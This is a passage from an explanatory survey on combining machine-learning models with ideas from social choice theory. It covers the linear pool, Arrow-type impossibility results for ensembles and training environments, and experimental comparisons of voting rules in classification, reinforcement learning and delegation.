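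| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| neither | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

In source 1's sample, a has a frequency of 1/3, b has 1/2, and both together have 1/6, so a and b are independent. They are also independent in source 2's sample, where the frequencies are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. In the combined sample, a has a frequency of 5/12 and b has 7/12. The product of these is 35/144, but a and b occur together in 1/4 of cases, or 36/144, so they are dependent.

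The linear pool with equal weights gives the combined frequencies. More generally, if a source's probabilities are the frequencies in its sample, multiplying them by the sample size recovers its counts. Adding the sources' counts and dividing by the total number of cases gives a weighted average of their probabilities, with each source weighted by its share of the data. This answers a common criticism of the linear pool, that its weights are arbitrary.

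In the example, the true distribution matches the combined frequencies, so the dependence is real and a pool that preserved independence would be wrong. With real data, twelve cases would be far too few to establish such a weak dependence. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska also acknowledge the opposite danger, that truly independent events almost always look slightly dependent in finite samples.

Their argument for the linear pool depends on several assumptions:

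- The samples do not overlap, and they contain no errors or missing values.
- The combined data are independent draws from the true distribution.
- The sources are maximum-likelihood learners, which here means that they use the observed frequencies as their probabilities.
- Whoever combines the distributions knows each source's share of the data.

Sources may also start from prior beliefs. The formula then needs a correction, which shrinks toward zero as the data grow.

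The sources may even sample different populations, as long as the goal is to describe the combined population. Suppose the two sources in the spam example are offices of one company that receive equal amounts of mail. Across the company, morning messages are more likely to be spam because more of them go to the office with more spam. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, call this pattern Yule's association paradox, in which two variables are unrelated within each group but related in the whole. The linear pool correctly describes the company's mail, but a filter that has access to the receiving office should ignore the arrival time.

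Common ensemble methods fit this account imperfectly. Bagging's samples are equal in size, which would justify equal weights, but they overlap. Boosting fits less well because its later classifiers do not learn from a representative sample.

### Tests on Bayesian networks

Maynard-Reid and Chajewska also tested an algorithm based on the linear pool, in which the sources are Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. The algorithm searches for a network that fits the linear pool of the sources well, but it penalizes complexity. This penalty can remove weak dependencies that averaging or chance has introduced.

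They used two known networks. Alarm has 37 variables and comes from a system for monitoring intensive-care patients, and Asia is an artificial network with eight. In each test they drew data from the network, had two sources learn from separate parts of the data, and combined the results. They then measured how far the combined distribution was from the true one, and compared that distance with those for each source and for a network learned from all the data.

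- On Alarm, with 200 to 20,000 cases in total, the combined network improved on the sources and came fairly close to the one learned from all the data. The search was limited to a single starting point.
- On Asia, with 200 to 3,000 cases and five runs per setting, it consistently improved on the sources and came close to the network learned from all the data.
- In a version of Asia with doctors in San Francisco and Cincinnati, whose patients differed in smoking and travel, it was much closer to the overall distribution than either doctor's network.
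- Generating artificial cases from the sources' networks and learning from those did worse than the sources themselves, often by a factor of ten.

The algorithm needs an estimate of the total number of cases to set its complexity penalty, but a rough one is enough. With 100 cases, the algorithm still improved on the sources when the estimate was as low as about 56 or as high as 1,000. Lower estimates made the penalty too strong, so the networks had too few arrows.

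The results suggest that the linear pool can work well even though it violates independence preservation. But the data met the main sampling assumptions, which favored the linear pool, and Maynard-Reid and Chajewska did not compare it with the logarithmic pool.

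## How later researchers took up the question

The ensemble paper by Pennock and colleagues seems to have had little direct influence on the later work that most resembles it. The one clear citation is in a paper by Maynard-Reid, one of its co-authors, and Chajewska. Their introduction cites it as an example of research on combining beliefs in machine learning. Immediately afterward they complain about poorly justified axioms, but they are criticizing aggregation research in general.

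Four later works on closely related questions do not list the paper among their references:

- Kedziora's *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles*, which proves an Arrow-type theorem for ensembles.
- *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* by Chourasia and Singla (2019), which applies voting rules to programs that learn by trial and error.
- *Objective Social Choice* by Pitis and Zhang (2020), which asks how to combine votes about a question that has a true answer.
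- *The Power of Experimental Approaches to Social Choice* by Armstrong (2025), a doctoral thesis on voting rules and ensembles with 238 references.

These are only a few of the many works on combining models, and others may well cite the paper. Kedziora writes that little scholarship has studied the qualities of aggregation procedures, which suggests that he did not know of the 2000 paper. He builds directly on Arrow, Sen and later social choice theorists. His results probably resemble those in the 2000 abstract because both draw on the same theorems.

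### Arrow's theorem for training data

*Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) applies Arrow's theorem to an earlier stage of machine learning, the choice of a model during training. The voters are "environments", which are sources of data such as hospitals, demographic groups or mobile phones. The candidates are the models a learning algorithm could output. Each model has a risk in each environment, which is its average loss on that environment's data.

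Muandet sets four conditions, which closely match the axioms behind the dictatorship result for classifiers. Pareto optimality corresponds to unanimity, and independence of irrelevant hypotheses to independence of irrelevant alternatives. The invariance restriction corresponds to scale invariance, with each environment's risks in place of each classifier's scores. Collective intelligence corresponds to non-dictatorship, so no single environment may always determine the choice. Muandet also requires the algorithm's choices to be consistent. For example, if it chooses a model from a large set, it must also choose that model from any smaller set that contains it. He proves that no algorithm can meet all these requirements with three or more environments. The proof seems to work for two as well, if there are at least three models. Without the collective intelligence condition, the only algorithm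 left is one that minimizes risk in a single environment and ignores the rest.

Muandet's diagnosis is that performance cannot be compared between environments. Suppose three hospitals report these risks for two models:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average | Average if hospital 3 divides its risks by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model f | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Model g | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

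An algorithm that minimizes average risk chooses g, but it switches to f if hospital 3 reports its losses in a different unit. The invariance restriction forbids this switch. Muandet defends the restriction by noting that with a single environment, the unit never affects which model has the lowest risk. He adds that ignoring the unit protects an algorithm from trivial manipulation, such as a hospital inflating its numbers to gain influence.

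Like scale invariance for classifiers, the restriction is reasonable if the environments measure different things, such as errors on images and errors on text, but much less reasonable if all three hospitals count misdiagnoses.

However, making risks comparable would not be enough to escape the theorem as Muandet states it. His formal version of independence requires the algorithm to make the same choice whenever each environment's ranking of the models stays the same. This prevents the algorithm from using the size of any difference in risk, so one would have to relax this condition too.

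A common way to avoid the problem is to pool the data from all environments and train on the result. This minimizes an average of the risks that gives larger data sets more weight, so it violates the invariance restriction. It also requires the environments to share their data, which hospitals and phone users may refuse to do. Muandet concludes that researchers first need a trustworthy mechanism that gives environments an incentive to share data and other relevant information. He doubts that more data or larger models alone would help, since the theorem also holds when there are infinitely many models to choose from.

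### How much the choice of rule matters

Other researchers compared voting rules by experiment. Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)*, used 23 data sets and ensembles of 5 to 50 classifiers. Each classifier was a decision tree, a neural network or a support vector machine (a model that separates classes with a boundary), with some of its settings chosen at random. All of them learned from the same training examples. The classifiers then ranked the classes by probability, and one of four voting rules picked the winner. One of the rules was plurality. The other three work as follows:

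- Borda gives a class one point for every class ranked below it by each classifier, and chooses the class with the most points.
- Copeland chooses the class that wins the most pairwise majority votes.
- Kemeny finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the classifiers' pairwise comparisons as possible, and chooses its top class.

These rules can disagree. In an example from Cornelio and colleagues, two classifiers give four classes probabilities of (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3), and a third gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). Plurality, Copeland and Kemeny choose class 1. Borda chooses class 4, by seven points to six, as does averaging the probabilities. But deleting classes 2 and 3 switches Borda's choice to class 1, which violates Kedziora's requirement that deleting a class the ensemble did not choose never changes its choice.

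On real data, the rules performed almost equally well. The table shows average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.9006 |
| Copeland | 0.9002 |
| Kemeny | 0.9002 |
| Borda | 0.8983 |
| Summed scores | 0.8964 |
| Best single classifier | 0.8673 |

Plurality beat summed scores by 0.0042 and the best single classifier by about eight times as much. Ensemble size also mattered more than the choice of rule, as plurality scored 0.8885 with 5 classifiers and 0.9068 with 50.

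The gaps are small partly because 11 of the 23 data sets have only two classes, and with two classes all four voting rules reduce to majority vote. If the rules tie on those 11, plurality's average lead over Borda is about 0.0044 on the other 12, compared with 0.0023 on all 23, which is still small. The standard deviations are about 0.10, but they probably reflect differences in difficulty between data sets more than uncertainty about which rule is better.

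In these results, choosing a rule because it has a particular property sacrifices almost no accuracy on average. The results also suggest that violating an axiom does little harm on data like these. Plurality had the highest average accuracy even though it uses only each classifier's first choice. Cornelio and colleagues choose between rules by accuracy, although they consider it an advantage that the properties of voting rules are well studied.

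### Noisier and unequal voters

The choice of rule matters more when individual votes are less reliable. In simulations by Pitis and Zhang, voters ranked alternatives after seeing noisy samples of each one's true value. With 100 voters and very noisy samples, average regret (the true value of the best alternative minus that of the chosen one) was 0.69 for plurality and 0.33 for Borda. This is probably because a voter's first choice is often wrong when the noise is high, so the rest of the ranking contains useful evidence. The classifiers in VORACE were right much more often, so the lower places in their rankings had less to add.

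Pitis and Zhang also question anonymity, the axiom that every vote counts equally. They accept it for a rule that has nothing but the votes to go on. In their model, however, the rule also knows how many samples each voter saw. With two alternatives and equally noisy samples, they derive a weight of

√(c₁c₂ / (c₁ + c₂))

for a voter who saw c₁ samples of the first alternative and c₂ of the second. A voter with 8 samples of each gets a weight of 2, and one with 2 samples of each gets a weight of 1. A voter with 15 samples of one alternative and 1 of the other gets only about 0.97, despite having seen 16 samples in total, because a comparison is only as good as the weaker of its two estimates.

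For more than two alternatives, they could derive only an approximate rule, which treats a voter's pairwise comparisons as independent. With 100 voters, this rule reduced regret to 0.31, even when a third of the sample counts were incorrect. A classifier's nearest equivalent to a sample count might be the number of training examples of each class. But the derivation assumes that voters see different samples, and classifiers in an ensemble often share training data.

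This work belongs to a tradition that treats votes as noisy evidence and looks for the answer that best explains them. Pitis and Zhang cite a 1988 result by Peyton Young that Kemeny's rule gives the most likely true ranking under a standard model in which voters order each pair correctly with the same probability. They also cite Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed in 2005 that plurality and Borda are each optimal in this sense for some pattern of independent errors, while Copeland is not optimal for any. On this approach, the choice of rule depends on how the classifiers err, which researchers can study using data.

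### Voting on actions

Chourasia and Singla found even larger differences between rules in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their ensembles used a voting rule to combine ten estimates of each action's value and choose the next action. Several existing methods were voting rules under other names. For example, "rank voting" is Borda, and bootstrapped Q-learning is a lottery that picks one estimate at random and follows it for a whole episode.

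They also tested rules that elect several actions and then choose one of these at random. The Chamberlin-Courant rule, for instance, looks for a set of actions that gives each estimate at least one action it ranks highly. The tasks were grid puzzles, such as finding the key to a locked room, with a reward only on success. Scores are averages over 48 runs:

| Task | Averaging | Borda | Plurality | Lottery | Chamberlin-Courant |
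|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and key | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Several rooms | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Key corridor | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Obstructed maze | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The lottery is a dictatorship within each episode, yet it beat the other three rules that elect a single action on every task. Chourasia and Singla attribute its success to proportional representation, meaning that groups of voters have influence in proportion to their size. Over many episodes, the program uses every estimate and so tries a wider range of behavior, whereas averaging tends to cancel out minority views. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation across eight rules, and Chourasia and Singla hand-tuned the rules that elect several winners.

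The result is also unlikely to carry over to classifiers. In reinforcement learning, the combination rule affects which experiences the ensemble learns from, but the classifiers in an ordinary ensemble finish training before they vote, so they gain nothing from exploring.

### Counting violations

Armstrong uses simulations to estimate how often voting rules violate axioms, which the impossibility theorems leave open. In one set of tests, 50 voters ranked seven alternatives, and each rule elected between one and six winners. The voters' rankings came from many different models of how preferences might be distributed. Averaged over 13 axioms, the violation rates were:

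| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet axiom alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained to avoid violations | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| Plurality, extended to several winners | 9.9% | 61.9% |
| Following one random voter | 10.5% | 59.4% |
| Random winners | 23.7% | 84.5% |

The Condorcet axiom requires, roughly, that the winners beat the losers in pairwise majority votes. Borda's low average does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because independence of irrelevant alternatives is not among the 13 axioms. Several of the axioms concern the fair representation of groups, which is irrelevant to an ensemble that outputs one class. The violation rates also depend on the simulated preferences, and real classifiers may disagree in other patterns. Applying the method to ensembles would require choosing axioms that matter for classification and counting violations on actual classifier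 outputs.

Armstrong cautions that the neural network is not guaranteed to avoid bad outcomes and should not be used to decide political elections. It might be better suited to ensembles, since a rule for combining classifiers' votes does not have to be interpretable.

The thesis also tests ensembles in which classifiers can delegate their votes to others. Delegation can raise accuracy by moving weight to better classifiers, but it can also leave one classifier with most of the weight. In simulations of voters looking for a correct answer, Armstrong found that avoiding such dictatorships was the most important factor in a group's accuracy. One remedy is to make voters less likely to delegate to someone who already has many votes. Another is to shrink a vote each time it is passed on. If each pass halves the vote, a vote passed on twice counts for a quarter. On real data, ensembles with delegation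 largely kept these benefits and needed much less training than ordinary ones.

Armstrong suggests that the axiom of clone-proofness may be important for language models, though the thesis does not test this. The axiom requires that adding near-copies of an alternative not change the outcome, and a language model can easily produce several answers that differ only in wording. If five of nine voters prefer one answer but split three to two between two versions of it, the other answer wins under plurality with four votes.
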